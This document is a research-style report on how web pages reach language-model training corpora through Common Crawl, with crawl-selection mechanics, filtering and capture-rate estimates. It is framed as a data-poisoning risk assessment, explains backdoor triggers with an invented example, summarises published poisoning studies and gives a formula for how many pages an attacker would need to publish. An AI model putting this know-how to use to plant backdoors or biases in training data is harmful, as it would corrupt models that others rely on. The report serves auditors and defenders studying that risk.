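# How ordinary web pages reach language-model training corpora, and what that means for data poisoning

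## From a web page to a training corpus: the steps and the terms

A large language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, it learns to guess the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from an enormous body of text called the training corpus. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to follow instructions more reliably. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the usual size of a training corpus as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Nobody can read or label that much text by hand, so developers collect and clean it by machine, and much of it comes from the public web.

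Security researchers use the term data poisoning for placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Anyone can try this by publishing web pages, because some web pages end up in training corpora. Whether the attempt has a realistic chance of working depends on how many of the pages reach a training run, and on how many a model must be trained on before its behaviour changes.

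### Common Crawl and what it stores

Most open training corpora, and part of many closed ones, start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit with about 18 staff that has collected web pages since 2008. Its crawler, CCBot, is a program that fetches pages and keeps copies of them. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl roughly once a month, free of charge, usually with more than two billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that CCBot stored 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August. A registered domain is the name a publisher registers, such as example.com, together with every host under it. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new, and CCBot had visited the other two thirds before.

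A capture is a stored copy of one page from one crawl, so a page that CCBot fetches in ten crawls has ten captures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counts 194.9 billion captures across the 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026.

That is still only a sample of the web. CCBot takes a selection of pages from each domain and never copies a whole one, not even Wikipedia. In an interview for the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Stefan Baack that the archive's share of all existing addresses is "very, very small" (Baack, 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*). Crawls have also shrunk, from the three to five billion addresses each that Baack gives for 2017 to 2023 to 2.14 billion in August 2026.

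The archive comes in several layers:

- Raw captures, in files called WARC, hold the server's full response, including the page's HTML code. They took up 84.78 TiB, compressed, in August 2026.
- Metadata files, called WAT, hold page headers and the links between pages (13.92 TiB).
- Extracted text, in files called WET, holds the words without the code (5.84 TiB).
- Two indexes list every stored address and where its capture sits (about 0.2 TiB each).

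CCBot saves the HTML as the server sends it and does not run the page's scripts, so text that a script loads after the page opens is missing from every layer.

For risk assessment, the indexes matter most, because a site owner, corpus builder or auditor can use them to check whether a given crawl holds a particular address. Using them to calculate a capture rate, the share of a site's published pages that a crawl stores, is harder. Common Crawl introduced a 2026 post on the subject by warning that the answer is "a lot more complicated than you might think". One difficulty is that the index counts only the pages CCBot stored, and usually only the site's owner knows how many were published.

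### From the archive to a crawl-derived corpus

Developers filter the archive's captures before training on them, because the archive contains menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and hate speech, and Common Crawl deliberately leaves most of the sorting to its users. The resulting training dataset is called a crawl-derived corpus. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), the peer-reviewed companion to Baack's audit, describes the usual steps. Developers keep the languages they want and remove pages with listed keywords or odd formatting. They then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained on text they consider good, and discard pages that score below a threshold. They also remove repeated pages and passages, a step called deduplication.

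Filtering on this scale discards nearly everything. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI took 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2016 to 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over one per cent of the original volume.

Most builders skip this work and reuse a corpus that someone else has filtered. Google's C4, built from a single crawl in 2019, was an early favourite, and Hugging Face's FineWeb followed in 2024. These open corpora depend almost entirely on one source, Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies every document in FineWeb and in DCLM, another widely used open corpus, and 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models.

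### How far language models rely on it

Of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 (64%) were trained on one or more filtered versions of Common Crawl. This standard figure comes from Baack's Mozilla audit, for which he read the paper behind each model. The true number could be higher because some developers, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 2, gave no information about their data.

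Most later statements of the same point trace back to this count. Common Crawl's own overview repeats the 64%, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites Baack for its claim that filtered Common Crawl text still feeds the most widely used models. No comparable audit covers the models of 2024 to 2026, and less public information is now available to build one. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that its researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added companies they had not scored before.

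The EU has tried to reverse the trend with its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026.

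California's disclosure law, AB 2013, has led to more disclosure. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documentation by 1 January 2026, in varying detail, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. Another firm, Goodwin (2026), describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on each of the statute's twelve categories. A risk assessor would need more specific information about what share of the training mix came from web crawls, and which crawls it came from.

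The route from web page to training data is documented for open corpora. It is reasonable to presume that the large closed models also train on data that came by this route, but how much is unknown. Several of the companies behind those models also run their own crawlers.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose several hundred web pages about gardening mention an invented holiday, "Plumwick Day", and each page switches from English to French right after the name. A model that learns this pattern answers gardening questions in English until a user types "Plumwick Day", then continues in French. The switch is a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen phrase, called the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor because almost nobody types the trigger.

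Poisoning can also work without a trigger. For example, Graf and colleagues planted question-and-answer texts that favoured one car maker over another, to bias the model's answers towards that maker whenever the subject came up.

### Who is in a position to try

Poisoning experiments and news reports involve people with very different access to training corpora. The table lists five kinds of access. An open publisher's only access to a corpus is through the pages they put on websites they control.

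| Position | Controls | Cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Open publisher | Text, number and timing of pages on their own sites | Whether CCBot fetches the pages, whether filters keep them, what a closed laboratory does with the rest |
| Commenter on other people's sites | The words of the comment | The rest of the page, the site owner's moderation, and every later step |
| New owner of an address that a dataset already lists | Everything now at that address | Whether and when a developer downloads it again |
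| Editor of a shared site such as Wikipedia | The wording of an edit | How long other editors let it stand, and when a corpus builder copies the site |
| Insider at a laboratory | The corpus or the training code itself | Whether colleagues notice, and how much of the effect survives later fine-tuning |

Some datasets distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself. Anyone who trains on such a list must download the pages again and gets whatever is there at the time, which may be content the new owner of an address has put up. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can poison training data by buying listed addresses or by editing Wikipedia. The main appeal of both methods is that they target sources already known to be in the data. But they reach less of the data; Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

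The open publisher's position is the weakest, and by far the most people could be in it. A publisher can still find out afterwards whether a page got into an open corpus, because the Common Crawl index is public and the makers of corpora such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma release both their data and their filtering tools. Defenders can run the same checks on the same files. With a closed model, the publisher can check only whether the page was crawled.

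Researchers who study how poisoned documents change a model normally mix them into the training data themselves, as an insider could. Their results describe what happens once the documents are there. The results need adjustment before they apply to an open publisher, who still has to get the documents into the training data.

### The chain from page to training run

Four quantities decide how many of an open publisher's documents arrive:

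expected poisoned documents in a training run = pages published × capture rate × retention rate × share of the corpus sampled for training

The publisher directly sets only the number of pages published. The capture rate is the share of those pages that the crawl stores. The retention rate is the share of captured pages that the corpus keeps after filtering and deduplication. The sampled share is the share of the finished corpus that the developer trains the model on. As a hypothetical example, if a publisher puts up 1,000 pages and the capture rate is 20%, the retention rate 10% and the sampled share 50%, ten documents reach the model.

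The result means little unless it is compared with the number of documents needed to change the model, which was about 250 for a simple backdoor in one much-cited experiment. The number of pages the publisher must put up is the number of documents needed divided by the product of the three rates. In the invented example, one document survives for every 100 pages published, so 250 surviving documents would take 25,000 pages.

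GPT-3 shows why the last factor belongs in the formula. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* puts OpenAI's filtered Common Crawl text at about 400 billion tokens and its weight in the training mix at 60%. *Common Corpus* (2025) gives 300 billion tokens for the whole training corpus. GPT-3 therefore trained on about 180 billion tokens of the filtered crawl, so a page that had passed every filter still had only a roughly 45% chance of being used. Baack's figure for the same model, more than 80% of tokens from Common Crawl, probably counts the text OpenAI had available, not the text it used in training. The factor can also exceed one, when a developer repeats a favoured source several times.

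The closest published precedent for this kind of accounting is an estimate that Graf and colleagues call HalfLife. It deals with comments on other people's pages and multiplies three probabilities:

- that a page accepts comments: 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl showed signs of a comment system
- that the comment survives the conversion of HTML into plain text: 71.9%
- that the page then passes Dolma 3's filters: 5.5%

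The product is 0.13%, but the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%. The researchers simulated all of this on stored pages and in sandboxes, and posted nothing on live sites.

The 0.13% estimate does not fit an open publisher. It is too high for someone with a new website, which CCBot may not have fetched. Every page in the sample came from Common Crawl, so it had already been fetched, and the "captured" step in the formula measures only text extraction. The estimate is also too low in one respect, because an open publisher needs no comment form and so loses nothing at the 3.4% step. Finally, it has no sampling term and relies on the filters of a single corpus.

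Corpus builders usually merge many crawls, so the formula's capture rate should be the share of pages stored in at least one of the crawls they used. A page captured ten times should still count as one document after deduplication. Some builders also have a model rewrite web text before training, which the formula doesn't account for. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning, while cruder poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, lost its signal.

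An expected number is also an average, and pages on one site tend to be included or excluded together. If a corpus builder discards the domain, all of its pages are excluded; if CCBot crawls the site heavily, many may get in. An expectation of ten documents can therefore describe a publisher who nearly always gets about ten into the corpus, or one who gets in a hundred one time in ten and none otherwise.

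## How Common Crawl finds a new site and decides how many pages to fetch

Before each crawl, Common Crawl draws up a list of a few billion addresses. CCBot works through that list rather than following links as it goes, so how much of a new site it captures depends mostly on how many of the site's addresses are on the list.

Most of what outsiders know about the list comes from Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl. He described the whole cycle in a set of lecture slides, *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023). A few months earlier, he had explained the scoring on the organisation's mailing list, in reply to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022). When Allison asked in *URL seeds?* (2024) how Common Crawl seeds the crawl "nowadays", Nagel answered that some weights and thresholds had changed slightly but the approach had not. The 2026 crawl announcements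 mention no change of method either. Nagel's figures for the inner workings date from 2022 and 2023, when a crawl held about three billion pages, so some have probably come down since.

### Where the addresses come from

Common Crawl keeps the addresses it knows about in a database called the CrawlDb. In early 2023 the CrawlDb held 25 billion addresses and cost about $40 a month to store. Before each crawl, Common Crawl adds addresses from three places:

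- Links in the preceding crawl. The pages of an average crawl contained more than 500 billion links, which pointed to over 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl sampled about 4 billion of these.
- A small side crawl, which runs immediately before the main one. It starts from the homepages of 40 million known hosts and domains and follows links for nine rounds in a single day, taking high-priority links first. It yielded about 1.5 billion addresses.
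- Sitemaps, which are files in which a site lists its own pages. Common Crawl sampled about 4 billion addresses from 20 million of them.

All three favour sites that Common Crawl already knows. The first needs a link on a page that CCBot has fetched, and the second starts from homepages already on file. A new site can't count on its sitemap being read, because Common Crawl always samples sitemaps for top-ranking domains but only sometimes for lower-ranked ones. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a discussion begun by Behrendt (2022), Nagel said that about 12 million domains supplied addresses through sitemaps when CCBot was crawling more than 30 million domains, so most crawled domains got in without one.

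Common Crawl has no obvious way to find a new domain if no crawled page links to it. Links on social networks are unlikely to help much, because CCBot is not allowed to fetch large parts of social media and so cannot find the links there.

Common Crawl also adds some addresses by hand. For the July 2026 crawl, it tried 6.6 million addresses of llms.txt files, which some sites publish as a guide for language models. According to Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, most of these addresses came from a random sample of hosts that CCBot had recently fetched without problems, so this experiment too reached mainly known sites. The Web Languages initiative instead collects links from volunteers for the seed crawl. In 2025, Common Crawl asked native speakers to review the quality of these links.

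Common Crawl also removes an address from its database after not observing it for 13 months. The deletion affects only future crawls, so captures from earlier crawls stay in those crawls' archives, where corpus builders can still use them.

### Scoring the addresses and cutting the list

The CrawlDb holds several times more addresses than CCBot can fetch in a month. To choose among them, the software computes what Nagel calls a generator score for each address:

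1. It starts from the page's own score, which reflects the rank of the domain and the links that point to the page.
2. It adds a small amount for every day since CCBot last fetched the page, and more if CCBot has never fetched it.
3. It subtracts a small amount for every day since the address last turned up.
4. It subtracts a set amount if the last attempt found an error, such as a missing page, or found that the page had not changed.

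The software then drops every address that scores below a threshold. It sorts the rest by score and takes them from the top until it reaches a limit for the domain or the host. A similar limit applies earlier, when addresses enter the CrawlDb, to avoid storing millions of addresses from one site when CCBot could never fetch them all.

Nagel did not publish the size of the adjustments, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a small site has a homepage, an old article and a new article. The homepage has a page score of 0.60 and gains 0.03 because CCBot last fetched it a month ago, for a total of 0.63. The new article has a page score of 0.10 and gains 0.50 because CCBot has never fetched it, for a total of 0.60. The old article also has a page score of 0.10. It gains 0.03 for the month since its last fetch and loses 0.05 because it had not changed, for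 a total of 0.08. CCBot fetches the homepage and the new article and skips the old one.

In real crawls, a few high-scoring pages appear nearly every time, while an ordinary page that never changes may appear once and then not again for a long time. For poisoning, though, one capture is enough if a corpus builder uses that crawl.

The selection is deterministic once the CrawlDb is full, but Common Crawl fills it by randomly sampling links and sitemap entries. Two similar new sites can therefore fare differently for no reason either publisher could discover.

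According to the 2023 slides, CCBot fetched 3 billion of the 4 billion addresses on the list, reaching 35 million of its 45 million domains. The other quarter of the addresses failed because the page returned an error, the site's robots.txt file disallowed CCBot, the network had trouble, or one of the cheap rented machines that Common Crawl used broke down.

Time rarely limits how many pages CCBot can fetch from a small site. It waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so it could fetch 800 pages in a little over an hour. The delay matters for the largest hosts, because a 14-day crawl allows at most about 242,000 requests to each. Distance also has some effect on fetch speed. From a data centre in Virginia, CCBot took about 0.6 seconds to fetch 100 KiB from a Canadian (.ca) address and 1.8 seconds from a Chinese (.cn) one. Nagel listed this as one reason why Common Crawl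 may contain too much English.

### Harmonic centrality

Nagel told Allison that the crawl is "a stratified sample", one that divides a population into groups and takes a set number from each. Here each registered domain is a group, and its harmonic centrality rank determines how many addresses Common Crawl takes from it.

Harmonic centrality measures how few link steps separate a domain from all the others. Common Crawl builds a graph in which every node is a domain and every arrow is a link from one domain to another. The score of a domain *v* is

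H(v) = Σ 1/d(u,v), summed over every other domain u

where d(u,v) is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A domain one step away adds 1 to the score, a domain two steps away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to *v* adds nothing.

Suppose a web has five domains: a newspaper, a university, a blog, a forum and a new site. The forum links to the blog, which links to the newspaper and the new site. The newspaper and the university link to each other. The new site doesn't link to any of the others. The table shows the number of steps from each domain to each of the others, with a dash where there is no path.

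| Score for | From newspaper | From university | From blog | From forum | From new site | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.50 |
| University | 1 | | 2 | 3 | – | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |
| New site | – | – | 1 | 2 | | 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 |
| Blog | – | – | | 1 | – | 1.00 |
| Forum | – | – | – | | – | 0.00 |

The forum scores zero, even though it links out, because only incoming paths count. Because the graph is so small, the new site scores higher than the blog that links to it. But if 30 million domains could reach the blog in four steps, the blog would get 7.5 million points from them. Those domains would reach the new site in five steps, so it would get 6 million points from them, plus one from the blog.

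From 2008 to 2012, Common Crawl ranked sites with PageRank, the measure that made Google famous, in which each page passes a share of its score to the pages it links to. From 2013 to 2015 it used rankings of 140 million websites and 22 billion pages donated by the search engine blekko, partly to avoid web spam. It has used harmonic centrality since 2017, and it still publishes both that score and PageRank.

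Nagel prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank on the grounds that it is more robust against link spam. Suppose someone registers 1,000 domains that nobody links to and points them all at one target. PageRank in its usual form gives every domain a baseline of 15% of the average score, even if nothing links to it, and a domain passes on 85% of its score, so together the 1,000 domains bring the target to about 128 times the average score. Under harmonic centrality they give it 1,000 points, one for each domain. If 30 million domains can already reach the target in five steps, it has 6 million points, and the extra links raise its score by less than 0.02%.

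Harmonic centrality and PageRank can rank the same site very differently. In Nagel's comparison of American universities, stanford.edu ranked 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, and byu.edu ranked 394th and 2,736th.

The ranking is more robust but not immune to spam, and a single spam cluster still took up 1.5% of the October 2017 crawl. No one has independently checked how well the ranking picks out sites worth crawling. Nagel wrote in Behrendt's thread that he had compared it with other public site rankings and could not say whether it was better or worse. The other rankings covered only the top million sites, while Common Crawl needs ranks for tens of millions.

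A new domain also has to wait for its rank. Until it has one, it counts as unseen, which puts it in the lowest class for page limits. According to the 2023 slides, Common Crawl computed ranks from three monthly crawls and used them to guide the next three. If a domain's first incoming link appeared in January, its rank would be based on the January to March crawls and would affect the crawls from April to June. Common Crawl now publishes a new graph every month, covering the latest three crawls, so the wait may be shorter today.

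### URL budgets

A URL budget is the maximum number of addresses that Common Crawl will consider from one domain or host. Nagel's slides give the limits for 2022:

| Limit per crawl | Top-ranked domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per registered domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

The limits for domains in between follow a logarithmic scale. Common Crawl caps subdomains because spammers can create huge numbers of them at almost no cost, and CCBot has to look up a new host and read a new robots.txt file for each one.

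These are upper limits, and a new site will probably not come near them. If CCBot had fetched 1,000 pages from each of the 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 crawl, the crawl would have held 33.6 billion pages, 16 times its actual size.

The ceilings are still useful to a risk assessor because they limit the capture rate. Under the 2022 limits, a new domain can have at most 1,000 pages in any one crawl, which is 20% of a 5,000-page domain and 2% of a 50,000-page one. The remaining pages could enter later crawls, since the scoring favours pages that CCBot has never fetched. A publisher who spreads the same pages over many domains faces a separate limit on each, but every domain must also be discovered.

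On blogging platforms, millions of people publish under one registered domain and share its limits. In the 2021 graph, blogspot.com ranked 24th and had 5.2 million known subdomains. A blog there shares a budget far larger than a new domain's, but competes for it with millions of other blogs. With a limit of 500,000 subdomains per crawl, no more than about one in ten could appear. The registered domain's rank alone is therefore a poor guide to an individual blog's exposure.

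### What recent crawls contain

Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat (2026), in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, counted 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, an average of about 62 pages per domain. CCBot had never visited 479 million of the addresses before, about 23% of the total. The share of new addresses was unusually low that month, as a comparison with other recent crawls shows. (The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.)

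| Crawl | Pages (billions) | Registered domains (millions) | New addresses (millions) | Share new | Pages per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.39 | 38.6 | 801 | 34% | 62 |
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 38.5 | 747 | 29% | 68 |
| February 2026 | 2.10 | 37.1 | 626 | 30% | 57 |
| May 2026 | 2.16 | 33.9 | 668 | 31% | 64 |
| June 2026 | 2.10 | 33.6 | 479 | 23% | 62 |
| July 2026 | 2.14 | 33.2 | 603 | 28% | 64 |
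| August 2026 | 2.14 | 33.1 | about 700 | 33% | 65 |

Common Crawl's crawls now cover fewer domains. The number fell 14% in eleven months, from 38.6 million in *September 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan, 2025) to 33.1 million in the August 2026 announcement (Paris and colleagues, 2026). It was still 37.1 million in *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026), and most of the drop had happened by *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). The number of pages peaked at 2.61 billion in *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) and has since settled at around 2.1 to 2.2 billion. Common Crawl reports 2.17 billion for September 2026 and 2.16 billion for October. Because pages and domains fell together, the average number of pages per domain has barely changed.

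The average of 62 pages per domain is a poor guide to what a new site can expect, because a few very large sites account for a large part of every crawl. Wikipedia alone has roughly 3.7 million pages in a single crawl, as many as 60,000 average domains. The typical domain probably has far fewer pages than the average.

The share of new addresses does not show how many sites are new, because most new addresses could belong to old sites, and some are the same page under a slightly different address. The monthly announcements do not give the number of domains that appear for the first time, which would be the most informative figure about an open publisher with a new site.

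The web graph gives a rough idea of how many domains Common Crawl knows about but does not fetch. The graph built from the crawls of June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, and CCBot captured pages from 33.1 million in August, about 28% as many. Common Crawl explains part of the gap in its notes on an earlier graph of 269 million hosts, three quarters of which had no recorded links to other hosts. Some of these had returned only error pages, some actually had no such links, and others had never been crawled and were in the graph only because a crawled page linked to them.

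### The core and the shell

Some domains appear in every crawl, and others come and go. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, July 2026), a paper by three Common Crawl researchers, models this turnover using the 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025.

They started with a simple model, an urn full of domains. In each round the crawler draws a fraction *c* of the urn, called the coverage. A fraction *α* of the domains then survives to the next round, and new ones replace the rest. If every domain behaves alike, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear *t* crawls later should be

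g(t) = c × α^t

which shrinks towards zero as the crawls get further apart.

The same two numbers should also predict how many different domains turn up when several consecutive crawls are combined. Paris and colleagues estimated *c* and *α* once from the overlap between crawls and once from the combined count, and got different answers. The overlap implied a stable population of domains, while the combined count implied much more turnover, so domains do not all behave alike.

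The researchers resolved the conflict by splitting the urn in two. A core, which makes up a fraction *κ* of the domains, never disappears and features in every crawl. The remaining domains form a shell, with its own coverage and survival rate. The overlap becomes

g(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

where *c* and *α* now describe only the shell. Both methods then gave a core of about 0.4.

Suppose that the shell has a coverage of 0.78, the value the paper quotes for Common Crawl's domains, and a survival rate of 0.9, which is invented for this example. Then 82% of the domains in one crawl reappear in the next, 53% reappear 12 crawls later, and 41%, almost all of them from the core, reappear 36 crawls later. A shell domain stays in the urn for nine crawls on average, and CCBot fetches pages from it in about seven of them.

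Paris and colleagues treat the 0.4 as the core's share of all the domains in the urn. But they define overlap as a share of the domains in one crawl, so the level at which it settles should be the core's share of a crawl. That share is larger than the core's share of the urn, because CCBot never misses a core domain. On this second reading, with a shell coverage of 0.78, the core would be about a third of the urn. If the 2020–2025 pattern still holds, a crawl the size of August 2026's would imply about 15 million core domains on the first reading and about 13 million on the second.

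A new domain would start in the shell if it got into the urn at all, but the model does not measure the chance that it would. The urn contains only domains eligible under Common Crawl's own policies, and the researchers infer its size from the crawls themselves. Coverage is a share of the urn, so it can be as high as 0.78 even though the August crawl captured only about a quarter as many domains as the web graph contains.

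The model also treats each domain as one unit, so a domain with one captured page counts the same as one with a million. The 0.4 therefore doesn't measure how many of a site's pages get in. Paris and colleagues fitted the model to individual addresses only for a different archive, the German Academic Web, which a different kind of crawler collects from about 150 university and research homepages. The core there was 0.06. The two archives differ too much for a direct comparison, but an archive can keep capturing the same domains while the pages it captures from them change.

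Finally, the two methods still disagreed about the shell's coverage after the core was separated out. The researchers took this as a sign that some shell domains are much more likely to appear than others, and left a version that accounts for rank to later work. A newly discovered domain with few links is probably among the less likely ones, so 0.78 would overstate its chance of appearing in any one crawl.

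### One small site over a year

Anyone can use Common Crawl's public index to track its coverage of a single site. The owner of suganthan.com, a small site about search marketing, built a tool that counts a site's captures and described the results in *Common Crawl Published a Manual for Being Visible to AI* (2026). The August 2025 crawl held two pages from the site, and by July 2026 the number had risen to 55.

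The owner also compared the July captures with the site's sitemap, which listed 97 pages. The crawl included 42 of them, or 43%. The other 13 captures were presumably of addresses missing from the sitemap.

One article appeared in only one of the last 12 crawls. CCBot had found it through a link in a newsletter, and the stored address included the newsletter's tracking code. Common Crawl would count that capture as a new address in its statistics even if CCBot had already fetched the article at its normal address, without the code. Discovery therefore depends on which links exist elsewhere on the web, and a publisher who searches the index only for normal addresses can miss captures.

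The budget does not explain the missing pages, because under the 2022 limits Common Crawl could have considered 1,000 addresses from even a domain in the lowest class, and it captured 55 pages from this site. The missing pages may not have entered the database, or may have scored below the threshold. CCBot may also have fetched some of them in earlier months and not returned.

The last possibility matters for any estimate of the capture rate. In a July 2026 post on measuring coverage, Common Crawl (2026) explained that CCBot returns less and less often to pages that seem to change slowly or never. The number of a site's pages it fetches in one crawl can therefore be much smaller than the number it has fetched over time and still considers fresh. Common Crawl's regular data releases omit this second number, but a test version of its host index includes it. By July, CCBot had stored at least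 43% of the pages in suganthan.com's sitemap across all its crawls, and possibly a good deal more.

The same gap appears on much larger sites. In a mailing-list thread titled *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a user asked about the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had 128,000 addresses in the December 2019 crawl. Nagel said this was about a tenth of what Bing and Google reported, and that he would check how coverage grew when several monthly crawls were combined.

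The 43% comes from one site, so it should not be used directly to estimate how likely a page is to reach a training run. The site's owner works on visibility in search engines, and the site may well have more links pointing to it than an ordinary new site. The number of pages available also depends on which crawl is used. A corpus built from the August 2025 crawl alone could have included at most two of the site's pages, while one built from the July 2026 crawl could have included 55. The owner believes that better-connected domains get more pages crawled, which fits Nagel's account, but the record does not show what caused the increase from 2 pages to 55.

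The evidence gives only a range for how many pages Common Crawl will capture from a new domain. It captures none if it never discovers the domain. If it does, the 2022 limits allow up to 1,000 addresses per crawl, but the one documented small site started with two captured pages and had a few dozen after a year. An auditor could narrow the range with public data by listing domains that appear in the web graph for the first time and counting their captures over the next twelve months.

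## What keeps a page out of the crawl, and how to check

A page can be on Common Crawl's list of addresses and still not be captured. CCBot may be stopped by the network in front of the site, a firewall, robots.txt or the server, and even a successful fetch can miss part of the text. An open publisher controls the site and can let CCBot in, so these obstacles do little to stop a deliberate attempt to poison the data. They matter more for working out which other sites are missing from the archive.

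### Blocks at the content delivery network

Many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers receive visitors' requests first, answer many from stored copies and refuse some. Refused requests never reach the site's own server, so the owner may not know about them. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, a post for Common Crawl, Burns (2026) gives default CDN settings that refuse requests as one reason a page that ranks well in Google can be missing from AI systems.

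Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about 20% of the web, has the best-known default. On 1 July 2025, it announced that it would block AI crawlers "by default", though the same press release says that it asks the owner of each new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow them (Cloudflare, 2025). More than a million customers had already turned on a one-click block that it introduced in September 2024.

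A year later, Cloudflare (2026) announced a new default under which domains added from 15 September 2026 would block crawlers that collect training data, but only on pages that display ads. The announcement does not name CCBot, but Cloudflare's documentation already classed it as an AI bot (Ansar, Sperotto and Holz, 2025, *Web Crawl Refusals*), so the block presumably covers it. The rule protects advertising income and does not depend on who runs a site or whether its text is reliable. Site owners can change the setting.

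### Firewalls

A firewall inspects each request and may refuse it or respond with a challenge, such as a script that a browser would run. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it fails that kind of challenge even if the site owner never meant to exclude it.

Ansar and colleagues measured refusals in Common Crawl's crawl of November and December 2023. They left out sites whose robots.txt disallowed CCBot, then searched the stored error responses from the others for explicit refusals, using 147 text patterns they had written. About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of the crawl, had refused CCBot at least once.

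Most of these refusals came from one company's policy. The firewall program ModSecurity accounted for 70% of the refusing domains, and 92% of those were on the servers of one hosting group, Newfold Digital, which blocked CCBot by name. Its rule affected over half a million sites.

About 80% of the refusing sites refused every request, so CCBot captured none of their pages. *Web Crawl Refusals* says in its abstract that most blocks ended within an hour, which presumably describes the remaining sites. CCBot can't easily distinguish a temporary refusal from a permanent one, because sites used 31 different status codes to refuse it. Code 429 is supposed to mean "too many requests, slow down", but 40% of the sites that used it refused every CCBot request.

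The 1.68% is a minimum, because the researchers counted only explicit refusals in the page's text. The figure also predates Cloudflare's one-click block, so the share is probably higher now.

### robots.txt

A site's robots.txt file specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, complies. Common Crawl says it treats the absence of a blocking rule as permission. A blocking rule can name CCBot or use a wildcard that applies to every crawler.

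Chris Green posted on LinkedIn in August 2026 that about 492,000 sites name CCBot and that about 95% of those mentions block it, according to *Common Crawl Published a Manual for Being Visible to AI*. Green used data from the HTTP Archive, which records details of millions of websites every month. Calvano (2025) published the database queries for counts of this kind in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, so anyone can repeat them. The archive's July 2025 data covered 12.9 million sites. If Green's data covered about as many, roughly 3.6% of sites block CCBot by name.

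Other counts are quite different. The companies Zyte, TechnologyChecker and Thunderbit have published figures for CCBot, and Common Crawl made an older count from its own archive.

| Count | What it covered | Result for CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, older | 20.0 million robots.txt records | 1.8% name it |
| Green, from the HTTP Archive | about 13 million sites, if unchanged since July 2025 | about 3.6% refuse it |
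| Zyte | the company's own sample | 7.3% refuse it |
| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare data of 28 September 2026 | 4,242 robots.txt files | 10.1% refuse it |
| Thunderbit, 2026 | 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular sites | 16.3% refuse it |

Popularity probably explains much of the spread, since Calvano found that popular sites were more likely to have rules for AI bots, and Thunderbit looked only at popular sites. The counts also differ in how often a mention is a refusal. Zyte found 12 refusals for every permission, while the Cloudflare data had 2.6. Some files contain both kinds of rule for the same bot, and Calvano suspects that platforms such as Squarespace and Cloudflare add some of these automatically.

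Counts of sites that name CCBot also miss sites that block all crawlers with a wildcard rule. In a sample of 11,100 landing pages, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of sites refused AI crawlers by name and 27.2% refused all crawlers.

Cloudflare also offers to manage a site's robots.txt. According to *Common Crawl Published a Manual for Being Visible to AI*, this managed file reached 3.8 million domains whose owners had never written one. The sample Cloudflare published in July 2026 allows every crawler to fetch the site but adds a signal that the owner does not want the content used for training. A crawler that looks only for disallow rules would still fetch the page, and the corpus builder would have to decide whether to honour the signal.

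### Errors, scripts and size limits

A request that gets past all of this can still run into a missing page, a server that does not answer, or a redirect. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how sites try to keep AI crawlers out, notes that CCBot does not follow redirects. If example.com only forwards visitors to www.example.com, a search for example.com may turn up nothing useful.

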